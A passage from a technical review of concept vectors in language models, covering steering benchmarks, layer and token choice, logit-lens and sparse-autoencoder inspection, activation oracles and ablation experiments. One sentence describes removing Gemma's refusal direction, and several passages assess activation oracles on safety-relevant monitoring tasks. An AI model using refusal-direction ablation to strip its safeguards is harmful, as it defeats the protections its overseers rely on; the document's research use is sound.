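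To test steering, the researchers added each vector at 14 strengths while the model answered ten general instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an incoherent response scored 0 even if it was full of the concept. The researchers used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and reported the score on the other five.

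They also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector to detect and steer at the same time. During training, the method adds the vector in proportion to how strongly it detects the concept in the text. These are the averages over two layers in each model:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
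| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen with the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Gradient-trained vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Principal component of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component of the texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Difference-in-means, the probe and ReFT-r1 detected the concepts about equally well, but a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, which makes their results less impressive. For steering, asking the model in the prompt to include the concept worked better than any of the vectors. ReFT-r1 came fairly close to prompting on the smaller model, but not on the larger one.

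The probe detected concepts as well as difference-in-means but steered less than half as well, possibly because its weights partly cancel noise, as in the two-dimensional example. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Better detection did not improve steering for the autoencoder features either. Using the training data to choose the feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

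The principal components were unlikely to do well in this design. One version used only texts with the concept and subtracted their average, so it found the main way in which those texts differed from each other. The other paired texts at random from both groups, so in about half of the pairs the two texts did not differ in the concept. The gradient-trained vector's result is more surprising, because it steered worst of all even though the researchers had trained it to make the model produce the concept.

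### What later studies change

Several later studies ranked the estimators differently from AxBench. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the results from linear and logistic regression vectors higher than those from difference-in-means, whereas in AxBench the probe did worse than difference-in-means. The principal component never produced a valid program. All the methods worked about equally well for steering the models to translate between human languages.

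Their best results came from a recursive feature machine, which begins with a classifier f that need not be linear. At each training activation, the gradient ∇f shows which small change would alter the classifier's output most. The method combines these gradients into a matrix,

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

It then retrains the classifier, measuring distances between activations mainly along the directions with the most weight in M, and repeats. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the final M, the direction to which the classifier's output is most sensitive on average. Its sign is again undetermined, because negating every gradient would leave M unchanged.

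The recursive feature machine's advantage in detection depended on the test. On questions from the same hallucination benchmark as the training data, logistic regression on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 92.8% accurate and the recursive feature machine 91.6%. When the researchers applied the directions to a more general set of responses, logistic regression fell to 71.0% and the recursive feature machine to 82.0%. Combining the layers raised the recursive feature machine's accuracy to 84.6%. UC San Diego reports that newer and larger models were easier to steer in the later version of the study, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. The researchers could not test closed models such as Claude.

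Davarmanesh and colleagues compared the same five estimators on Llama-3.1-8B, using 512 concepts from Beaglehole and colleagues. The concepts included fears, moods, famous people and fields of expertise. Half the training prompts began with an instruction, such as to speak as someone afraid of marriage. All the prompts ended with the same four tokens from the chat template: a marker that opens the header of the model's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break.

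The choice among these four tokens made a large difference, even though none of them concerns marriage. For fears, difference-in-means steered successfully 72.5% of the time when the researchers read the activations at the opening marker, but only 6 to 7% of the time at the other three tokens. For moods, the opening marker was the worst of the four at 53.9%, while the line break gave 97.8%. A researcher who tried only the line break might have concluded that the model has no usable vector for most fears.

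They solve this by choosing the token separately at each layer, taking the one with the highest attention to the added instruction. This requires only the training prompts. Averaged over the five types of concept, it raised difference-in-means to 74.4%, compared with 78.2% for the recursive feature machine, 73.8% for principal components and 69.7% for logistic regression. At the opening marker, logistic regression had beaten difference-in-means, 55.1% to 49.4%. So the ranking of these estimators can change with the token, and the choice of token may matter more than the choice of estimator.

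The principal components did nearly as well as difference-in-means in this study because each pair contained one prompt with the concept and one without. AxBench's low scores for principal components thus reflect how Wu and colleagues formed the pairs more than how well the method works in general.

Davarmanesh and colleagues then changed the label for prompts that contain the instruction from 1 to the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction. Prompts now count for less if their statements give a fear of marriage little chance to appear. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the recursive feature machine's score from 78.2% to 94.8%. On Llama-3.1-70B, it lowered the score from 83.0% to 72.5%, and the graded labels caught up only when the researchers tripled the number of prompts.

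Difference-in-means can also use a weighted average. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) extracted a gender vector by weighting each prompt by the gap between the model's probabilities of answering "female" and "male". They also subtracted the average activation of neutral prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, projections onto this vector had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers, compared with 0.84 for ordinary difference-in-means.

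None of this overturns AxBench's finding about prompting. The 94.8% is the share of answers in which a judge recognised the concept, with no penalty for ignoring the instruction or writing badly. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, October 2026) is more relevant, and it still treats prompting as a strong baseline. In its tests on four models and five tasks, steering for only a short span, sometimes a single token, often kept much of the effect while doing less damage to the models' general abilities. This trade-off between effect and damage was competitive with prompting, and better in some settings.

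### Choosing the layer and the length

Researchers usually compute a vector at every layer and then choose which to use. The most direct way is to steer with each in turn and compare the outputs, but this is slow. Cyberey and colleagues instead picked the layer where projections onto the vector best predicted whether the model would answer "female" or "male" on held-out prompts. They excluded the 5% of layers closest to the output. For most of the eight models they chose a late layer, such as layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

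Davarmanesh and colleagues scored each layer by how often its chosen token had unusually high attention to the added instruction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were highest between layers 5 and 20. In the larger models, only a small group of layers scored highly, near the front in Llama-3.3-70B and near the back in the Qwen models, so there is no standard depth at which to look. Steering the highest-scoring layers worked better than steering the lowest-scoring ones, but steering all layers worked best for the 8B model.

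Researchers also have to choose the vector's length. A difference-in-means vector has a natural length, because adding it once moves the baseline average to the concept's average. The length of a classifier's weight vector instead reflects how confidently the classifier separates the groups. In the two-dimensional example, the discriminant is 7.1 units long, although the groups are only 2 apart. Most researchers therefore scale the vector to length 1 and use the steering strength α to set the size of the change.

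Strengths are hard to compare between models even when every vector has length 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues used such vectors with strengths between 0.4 and 1 for most of their Llama experiments and between 15 and 21 for Qwen2.5-32B. Wu and colleagues multiplied each strength by the highest projection of the activations onto the concept's vector in a set of texts, which at least ties the strength to values the model produces.

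Choosing the layer, token or strength by its test score can inflate that score. If the directions at all 32 layers of a model are useless and the test set has 100 texts, each layer should score about 50%, with a standard error of 5 points. The best layer will then score about 60% on average if the errors are independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it would not disappear. Researchers can avoid this by computing the vector on one set of texts, choosing the layer, token and strength on a second, and using a third only for the final score.

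Many studies skip the last step. Cyberey and colleagues reported how much their vectors reduced gender bias on the same prompts they had used to choose the layer, though they also tested the vectors on other tasks. Davarmanesh and colleagues asked five questions per concept and counted the best answer to each question across all the strengths. If steering succeeded 20% of the time at each strength, and the results were independent, the best of six strengths would succeed 74% of the time. Their comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute percentages. When they tested the old labels with the same longer list of strengths as the graded ones, the old labels' average stayed at about 78%.

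The effect of such choices can be calculated from the results of Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They tried to remove noise from activations by keeping only the k autoencoder features that best distinguished the two groups, along with the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. They tested four values of k on 50 prompts for each of six concepts, including sycophancy and refusal. With the best k for each concept, which they used in their comparison, denoising raises the average success rate of difference-in-means on Llama-3.1-8B from 19.7% to 25.7%. Averaged over the four values of k, the rate is only 21.8%. For linear probes, the best k raises the rate from 17.3% to 18.3%, but the average over k is 14.1%, which is worse than no denoising.

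## Inspecting what a vector responds to and promotes

A newly extracted vector's label is based only on the texts used to extract it. Before changing anything in the model, researchers can test the label with little effort by checking which passages project highly on the vector, which tokens it promotes and which other vectors it resembles, or by having a language model describe the vector.

### Text that projects highly on the vector

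The usual first check is to search a large amount of unrelated text and read the passages with the highest projections onto the vector. The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues extracted from Claude passed this check on a mixture of general documents and chatbot conversations.

The researchers also wrote twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog died that morning. For each message, they compared the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, with twelve emotion vectors. The vector for the implied emotion generally matched well. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) repeated the whole procedure, including the story-writing, on Llama 3.1 8B, and the intended emotion ranked first for 9 of the 12 messages.

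In Claude, all twelve messages also activated the "loving" vector. This makes more sense if projections at the colon reflect the reply that the model is about to write. In another test with eight prompts, emotion projections over the reply correlated more strongly with those at the colon (0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (0.59). A high "loving" projection at the colon therefore doesn't mean that the user wrote something loving.

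Top passages can convincingly suggest the wrong concept. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. (Reading one neuron is the same as projecting onto a vector with a 1 in that neuron's position and zeros elsewhere.) Among questions from Quora, the highest-scoring sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events. In novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

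Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A random direction has no intended meaning, so a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is very weak evidence that a direction stands for a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. Suppose song questions lie near (5, 3) and all other Quora questions near (1, 3), while dated events lie near (5, −3) and the rest of Wikipedia near (1, −3). Along the direction (1, 0), song questions then score highest in Quora and dated events score highest in Wikipedia. A researcher who looked at only one dataset would give the direction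 a neat but misleading label.

Their remedy is to use several datasets. Mixing them, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, helps less than listing the top passages for each dataset separately, because one dataset could supply all the top passages in a mixture. Reading passages from the middle of the projection range also helps. If a vector represents calm, moderately high projections should come from moderately calm text.

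### Templates that change only one quantity

A graded template keeps a message fixed except for one number that should make the concept stronger or weaker. In the Tylenol test from the emotion study, the template was "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". Hong used doses from 500 to 8,000 mg and reports that the "afraid" projection rises with the dose in Llama, as it does in the original figure for Claude.

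Sofroniew and colleagues also tried a message in which the user feels great after taking the drug and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg increased the projection on "terrified" in the later layers, but the early layers showed no clear difference at the digit itself. The model seems to combine the number with its context before the vector responds. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the vector responds to the danger of the situation rather than the user's expressed mood.

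Hong measured four emotions (afraid, happy, sad and calm) on each of six templates. Of the 24 combinations, 19 moved in the expected direction, compared with about 12 by chance. The absolute rank correlation between the number and the projection was above 0.7 in 20 of the 24, so at least one combination moved strongly in the wrong direction.

A vector that simply responded to large numbers would also pass the Tylenol test. To rule this out, researchers need templates in which a larger number is good news.

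### The tokens at both ends of the logit lens

Projections show what a vector responds to, whereas the logit lens shows which tokens it promotes when added. The output matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is as long as an activation. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of its row with the final activation. The logit lens uses the concept vector v instead:

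s_w = u_w · v

where u_w is the row for token w. One then sorts the whole vocabulary by this score.

Suppose the vector for calm is (0.6, −0.8, 0), and the rows are (2, −1, 0) for "relax", (−1, 2, 1) for "desperate" and (4, 3, 2) for "table". The scores are

relax: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

desperate: −1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −2.2

table: 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0

The model converts scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If we ignore normalisation, adding this vector to the final activation makes "relax" e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to "table", and "desperate" about 9 times less likely. Raising every score by 5 would not change any probability, so "suppresses" means that a token becomes less likely relative to other tokens.

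Sofroniew and colleagues list the top and bottom five tokens for twelve emotion vectors, including these:

| Vector | Promotes most | Suppresses most |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | leis, relax, thought, enjoyed, amusing | fucking, desperate, godd, desper, fric |
| Happy | excited, excitement, exciting, happ, celeb | fucking, silence, anger, accus, angry |
| Desperate | desperate, desper, urgent, bankrupt, urg | pleased, amusing, enjoying, anno, enjoyed |
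| Guilty | guilt, conscience, guilty, shame, blamed | interrupted, ecc, calm, surprisingly, sur |
| Angry | anger, angry, rage, fury, fucking | Gay, exciting, postpon, adventure, bash |

The top tokens mostly fit the vectors' labels. The calm and desperate vectors also look like rough opposites. The calm vector suppresses "desperate", and the desperate vector suppresses "amusing" and "enjoyed", which the calm vector promotes.

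"Angry" has no such counterpart, like "calm" or "gentle", in its bottom five. "Calm" appears in the bottom five only for "guilty". "Exciting" and "adventure" are pleasant but not calm, and "postpon", presumably the start of "postpone", has no obvious connection with the absence of anger. "Gay" could be there in its old sense of cheerful, as part of a name, or because of how angry text in the training data uses it, but the list doesn't show which.

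The baseline explains some of this untidiness. Each emotion vector is the average for one emotion minus the average for all 171, so a token's score is also a difference:

s_w(angry) = u_w · (average for angry) − u_w · (average for all emotions)

The tokens at the bottom of the angry vector's list are less typical of anger than of the other emotions it was compared with, but they need not be the opposite of anger. For example, if the angry average gives "adventure" a score of 0 and the average emotion gives it 2, the angry vector scores it at −2. "Adventure" then falls to the bottom because other emotions promote it, even though anger has no effect on it.

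The bottom of a vector's list of tokens is the top of the list for the reversed vector, so it shows in advance which tokens subtracting the vector directly favours. It doesn't show how the model will behave, because later layers may amplify the vector, cancel it or turn it into something else. Sofroniew and colleagues took their vectors from about two-thirds of the way through the model, which leaves the last third to change the effect.

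A newer method, the J-lens, is designed to account for these layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes how it estimates the average effect that a small change in an activation has on the final layer. This gives a matrix J, and the score becomes u_w · Jv, apart from normalisation. Because J is an average over many contexts, the J-lens can still miss what the vector does in a particular context.

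Even a random vector has top five and bottom five tokens, and people are good at finding themes in word lists. Hong used a stricter test that requires no interpretation, checking whether each emotion's own token was among its vector's top 20. It was for 57 of the 171 emotions. With Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, even one match would almost never occur by chance. The other 114 are harder to judge, since the model may split a word like "melancholy" into several tokens.

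### Comparison with other vectors

Researchers can use cosine similarity to compare a vector with others whose labels they already trust. Among the emotion vectors, fear was similar to anxiety and grief to sadness, while joy and sadness had a negative similarity. The main direction of variation among the vectors explained 26% of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues call this a sanity check, because an ordinary embedding model might arrange the emotion words similarly.

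The sign of a similarity can depend on the baseline subtracted from the activations. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for joy and (3, −1) for sadness, where the 3 is something that all emotional stories share. Their cosine similarity is 0.8. Subtracting the average of the two gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. With only two concepts, the result is always −1. With 171 emotions, subtracting the average barely constrains the similarity of any one pair, but a negative similarity still only means that joy and sadness lie on opposite sides of the average emotion.

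Judging a small cosine similarity also requires a baseline. The cosine similarity of two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically differs from zero by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a similarity of 0.12 is unlikely to be a coincidence, even though it looks low. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so vectors from unrelated concepts make a fairer comparison than random ones.

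Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, used cosine similarity to turn a vector into a picture. They extracted vectors for words such as "Jupiter" from Gemma 3 4B, which accepts both text and images. They then adjusted a grey image until its activations pointed in a similar direction to the vector. This kind of search can also produce patterns that only work on Gemma, so they asked GPT-5 what each picture showed. For vectors from layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and 70% of the seasons when told the category. Without the category, it reliably recognised only the animals. A failure is only weak evidence against a vector, because the search may have missed a suitable picture.

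### Decomposition with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can break a concept vector into parts using its thousands of features, many of them labeled, but the result may not reflect what is in the vector. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) tested this with a vector from Gemma 2 2B for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Four of the five strongest features were the same when the autoencoder was given a vector of zeros. The top feature had a strength of 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for the zero vector.

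The cause is the autoencoder's bias. It computes the strength of a feature as

a = max(0, e · x + b)

where e is the encoder vector, x the input and b a constant. The training activations all contain the large shared component, and b compensates for it. Subtracting one group's average from another's removes that component, so b has nothing left to cancel and activates the feature by itself. Making the vector longer doesn't help, since the shared component is still missing.

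A deeper problem is that the autoencoder cannot give a feature a negative strength. Of the features active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without corrigibility. The vector should contain these features with a minus sign, but the autoencoder sets their strength to zero.

Worse, a missing negative can cause a false positive. Suppose two features are (1, 0) and (−0.82, 0.57), which have a cosine similarity of −0.82. A vector that only removes the first feature is (−1, 0). Its projection onto the second is 0.82, so the autoencoder may activate the second feature even though it had no part in the concept. Mayne and colleagues found this with two real features whose cosine similarity was also −0.82. Feature 14004 was active on the prompts without corrigibility, but the decomposition included feature 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

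One proposal is to decompose the activations for the two prompts in each pair separately and then subtract one set of strengths from the other. Both inputs are then ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. But each difference includes errors from both decompositions.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, instead train a small autoencoder on differences between activations. Each difference is between an activation from a text with the concept and its nearest neighbour from the texts without it. The feature strengths still cannot be negative, but if the concept regularly removes something, the autoencoder can learn that removal as a separate feature.

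They also label the features differently, by adding each one to the model's activations, asking a language model to describe how the answers changed, and testing the description on new instructions. A vector for unsafe answers contained components related to refusing requests, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly analyse the input from those that affect the output. A label based on a feature's top passages describes only the first role, so it doesn't guarantee a matching effect on the output.

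### Descriptions written by a language model

Researchers must still interpret lists of tokens and features themselves. Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, insert an activation into a prompt in place of a word and have the model describe it. This needs almost no preparation, but the description may reflect common word associations rather than the activation. For example, the model might describe a vector for an unripe banana as something yellow. Gong and colleagues cite work in which such associations overrode the information in the inserted activation.

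Training can make the descriptions more reliable. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about activations. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the second layer they add the vector v to its activation h:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. Because of the rescaling, a negligible vector and a very large one with the same direction produce the same input. An oracle can therefore give a confident description of a difference that is mostly noise.

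Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on a mix of questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification and predicting the text around an activation. To test the oracles on known answers that did not appear in the text, they fine-tuned models to hint at a secret word without saying it, or to know facts about fictional people. When the prompt contained only a person's name, oracles for open models correctly answered about 14% of open-ended questions about these facts, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 correctly answered 35%.

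In the test most similar to reading a concept vector, the oracles read the difference between activations before and after fine-tuning. They had never been trained on differences, yet they could identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, about as well as an existing method that needs tuning for each task. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

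*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* is more pessimistic. In its tests, the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when pressed for details, the oracles confidently made them up. Many apparent successes came from text inversion, where the oracle reconstructs the words near the activation and answers from those. Given a vector averaged over stories about calm, a text-inverting oracle might describe a typical story without identifying the concept.

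Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues think the tests made the oracles look worse than they are (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). On a sycophancy task, one oracle was right 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No" regardless of the question. The difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases with an AUC of 0.83.

Bauer and colleagues also suggest asking an oracle the same question repeatedly. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases qualified. Requiring agreement filters out random guesses, but not mistakes the oracle makes every time.

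A vector may contain a concept even if an oracle doesn't mention it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between the presence of a concept in an activation and the oracle's ability to put it into words.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* check descriptions of activations during training. One copy of Claude describes an activation, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and the description scores well if the reconstruction is accurate, which penalises vagueness. But an accurate reconstruction doesn't prove the whole description is true, since the second copy could learn to use cues in the wording that mean something else to a human reader.

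Gong and colleagues developed Concept Lens for concepts that need several tokens. A token-level lens might find only "black" in an activation that represents a black hole. Concept Lens uses such tokens and the source prompt to generate candidates such as "black hole". It then puts each candidate in a fixed prompt, reads the activations over a neutral sentence that follows, and subtracts the background to get a vector for that candidate. Finally, it ranks the candidates by how well their vectors match the original activation.

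The researchers tested Concept Lens in five models on 2,400 sentences that only hint at an intermediate concept. The right concept reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases with the J-lens and 54.5% with another lens, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method that uses a fixed list. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, the figure was between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and lens, so most errors came from a missing candidate. When the right candidate is missing, the method may return the nearest wrong one. The researchers also replaced one concept's vector with another's inside the model, and the answers shifted towards the new concept. An averaged concept vector has no single source prompt, so applying Concept Lens to one would mean finding candidates without the help of such a prompt.

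### Models that name an injected vector

Another way to inspect a vector is to add it to a model's activations and ask the model what it notices. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, whose single-word vectors appeared above, tells the model that researchers may have injected a thought, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. Another model judges the answers. Half of the trials have no injection, to measure the false-alarm rate.

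At a steering strength of 4, Gemma3-27B reported the injection 66.1% of the time for the 242 concepts it detected most readily and 8.8% of the time for the other 258, an average of about 37%, with no false alarms. At a strength of 2, it reported 10.8% of injections and also named the right concept in 4.6%, which is less than half of its reports.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* then removed the model's refusal direction, on the theory that training the model to deny having thoughts had suppressed its reports. At the same strength, reports rose to 63.8% and correct identifications of the concept to 24.1%, while false alarms rose to 7.3%. The model still named the wrong concept, or none, in most of its reports.

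These figures need to be read alongside the false-alarm rate. Gemma's base version, before any training as an assistant, reported an injection in about 40% of the trials that had one and 42.3% of the trials that didn't, so its reports were no use for telling whether an injection had occurred. The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Describing an injection as something "on the tip of your tongue" lowered the success rate and raised false alarms, and asking the model to write a story about an AI in this situation led it to make up injections.

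Naming the concept is less impressive than detecting that something is out of place. If one adds a vector for bread in a late layer, the model may output "bread" simply because the vector promotes that token, which the logit lens would already have shown. Detecting that something is out of place requires a comparison with the context, and the study found that largely separate mechanisms handle detection and naming.

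A model's report that a vector was injected is also a poor guide to the vector's sign. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model readily noticed and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions, for example bread minus justice and justice minus bread. For 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times.

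## Adding and removing the vector to test its effect

Barenholtz used averaged word embeddings to reproduce much of the evidence that Claude's emotion vectors detect emotions. However, these embeddings cannot reproduce how a running model's output changes when researchers change its activations. Barenholtz therefore considers the steering results among the most likely sources of evidence about the model itself.

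### Addition and ablation

Steering replaces an activation h, at chosen layers and tokens, with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the concept vector and α the steering strength. Ablation instead removes whatever the activation already has along the vector. If u is the unit vector with the direction of v, then

h′ = h − (u·h)u

The average Arabic activation from the first example, (3, 1, 2), has a projection of 2.6 on u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Ablation subtracts 2.6u and leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose projection on u is 0. Addition changes every activation by the same amount, while ablation changes each one by its own projection on u. The length and sign of v don't affect ablation, because u always has length 1 and replacing u with −u gives the same result.

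Adding the vector tests whether its direction is sufficient to produce a behavior. If adding a calm vector turns an agitated reply into a calm one, the direction is sufficient to produce calm in that context. This doesn't show that the model normally produces calm that way, since a large added vector may work through a pathway that ordinary text never activates.

Ablation tests whether the model relies on the direction. If replies that would have been calm stop being calm, it probably does. If they stay calm, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, or a later layer may have restored the removed component. To keep the component from returning, researchers have to ablate at the later layers as well.

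Adding a vector and ablating it can give different results even when both tests are correct. Suppose either of two directions is enough to make a model refuse a request. Adding one causes a refusal, but ablating one has no effect while the other is present. If refusal instead requires both directions, ablating either one prevents it, and adding only one doesn't cause it.

### Why zero is not a neutral value

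In the example, the English texts have an average projection of 1.0 on u. Setting every projection to zero therefore changes the activations for English texts too, and puts the Arabic texts below the English average. If the model then produces nonsense, it may have lost the distinction between the languages, or its activations may just be unlike any that occurred in training.

The large component that all activations share makes this worse. Suppose that component has a length of 20 and the concept vector is at 84 degrees to it, nearly a right angle. Every text's activation then has a projection of about 2 onto the concept vector, even when the concept is absent. If the concept adds 1, two-thirds of what ablation removes comes from the shared component.

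Ablation to the average value avoids most of this. It removes the component and puts back a typical one:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + μu

where μ is the average projection over a set of reference texts. With the English texts as the reference, μ is 1.0 and the Arabic activation becomes (2.04, −0.28, 2). All texts now have the same projection, so later layers cannot use it to tell them apart, and the value is one that the model often encounters. The reference still matters. An equal mix of Arabic and English texts gives a μ of 1.8, which may be a value that hardly any real text has.

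Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) avoid the corresponding problem for input tokens in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* by training their model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct texts with masked tokens. The model therefore learns a representation of a position that carries no information. An ordinary language model learns no such representation for a missing direction.

### The preference experiment

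Sofroniew and colleagues used 35 vectors in an addition experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences, the source of the "blissful" result in earlier sections. They took 64 activities from eight categories, ranging from helpful and engaging to misaligned and unsafe. They gave the model all 4,032 ordered pairs of activities, started each answer with an opening bracket and compared the model's scores for the tokens A and B. The Elo scores included 2465 for being trusted with something important to someone, 1374 for formatting data into tables and 583 for helping to defraud elderly people.

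The projections came from a separate question, which asked the model how it would feel about each activity. Projections onto the "hostile" vector correlated with the Elo scores at −0.74, compared with 0.71 for "blissful".

The researchers split the activities into two groups of 32 and steered only one group. They added one vector at a time to the tokens of the steered activities, scaled to half the average length of the model's activations at that layer, and repeated all the comparisons. On average, "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the correlation between how well a vector had predicted the scores and how much it changed them was 0.85.

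In standard Elo scoring, one side gains the points that the other loses. If that holds here, a rise of 212 in the steered half means a fall of 212 in the control half, so the gap between them changes by 424 points. An activity that used to win half its comparisons against an unsteered rival would win about 92% of them after this steering, and about 3% after steering with "hostile".

Each of the 35 vectors changed the scores roughly as its correlation predicted, which is strong evidence that the vectors affect Claude's stated preferences. If any disturbance at an activity's tokens made Claude choose that activity more often, all 35 would have moved the scores in the same direction.

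But the 35 vectors are not independent tests. If only a vector's pleasantness affected the choices, the correlation of 0.85 could arise without Claude using anything specific to bliss or hostility. Adding a vector at the activity's tokens may also change how Claude interprets the activity, so that working on tables seems like a more pleasant kind of task when the bliss vector is added. And since the experiment only adds vectors, it doesn't show that Claude needs those vectors in order to have preferences.

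The small differences in activations that occur in ordinary conversations might have much less influence than the large ones added by steering. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, notes that the original chart of cosine similarities between Claude's activations and its emotion vectors, for the twelve messages that imply an emotion, uses a scale from −0.10 to 0.10. Adding a vector half as long as the activation, at a right angle to it, produces a cosine similarity of 0.45. If the scale covers the data, the steering produced a similarity several times larger than those messages did.

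Hong also repeated the preference experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The projections again predicted preferences, with correlations of 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile". But adding the "content" vector lowered the steered activities' scores by 4.6 points, and adding the "hostile" vector raised them by 0.7. Only 3 of the 35 vectors moved the scores in the expected direction, and the correlation between prediction and effect was −0.96.

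Hong attributes the sign to pleasant vectors making Llama reject unsafe and unpleasant activities more firmly, which outweighed the gains for helpful ones. To explain why the changes were small, Hong points out that Llama's Elo scores span a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but this cannot account for an effect 46 times smaller. A likelier reason is that Hong steered at a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues steered across several middle layers. Hong published the report independently and had an AI agent write the code, so the report is weak evidence against the result for Claude. But it does show that a correlation across vectors can be nearly perfect even when every effect is tiny.

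### The response to increasing strength

Doubling the strength rarely doubles the effect. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain why with the log-odds of a behaviour, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. In their account, adding a vector shifts the log-odds by a constant amount per unit of strength, and examples of the behaviour in the prompt shift them too:

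log-odds = b + aα + γNᵏ

Here b is the model's starting point, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and k are constants fitted to the data. Because k is below 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

With b = −4, a = 2 and no examples in the prompt, the behaviour has a 2% probability without steering. Steering strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 raise it to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%, forming an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A researcher who stopped at a strength of 0.5 would see the probability rise from 2% to 5% and might conclude that the vector has little effect. If examples in the prompt had already added 3 to the log-odds, the same strength would raise the probability from 27% to 50%.

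Bigelow and colleagues tested this with statements typical of a personality, such as a narcissistic one, asking the model whether it would say them. They combined 33 steering strengths with up to 128 examples in the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, the formula predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98, and it did as well on the 70B version. On phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. They interpret steering as changing the model's prior probability for a concept, and the examples as supplying evidence. The fit is more direct evidence for the additive formula than for this interpretation.

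The curve also breaks down at high strengths. It held between about −3 and 3 for the narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism statements, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for two sets of statements about nihilism. Outside those ranges, the probability of the matching answer went to 50%, which is chance.

A vector that merely breaks the model, so that it answers at random, can appear to have worked. The matching answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so random answers match the personality 50% of the time. If the model started at 2%, it would appear to have become far more narcissistic.

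In the simplified model from *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026), adding αv multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM) and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. M is the token's average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in baseline contexts.

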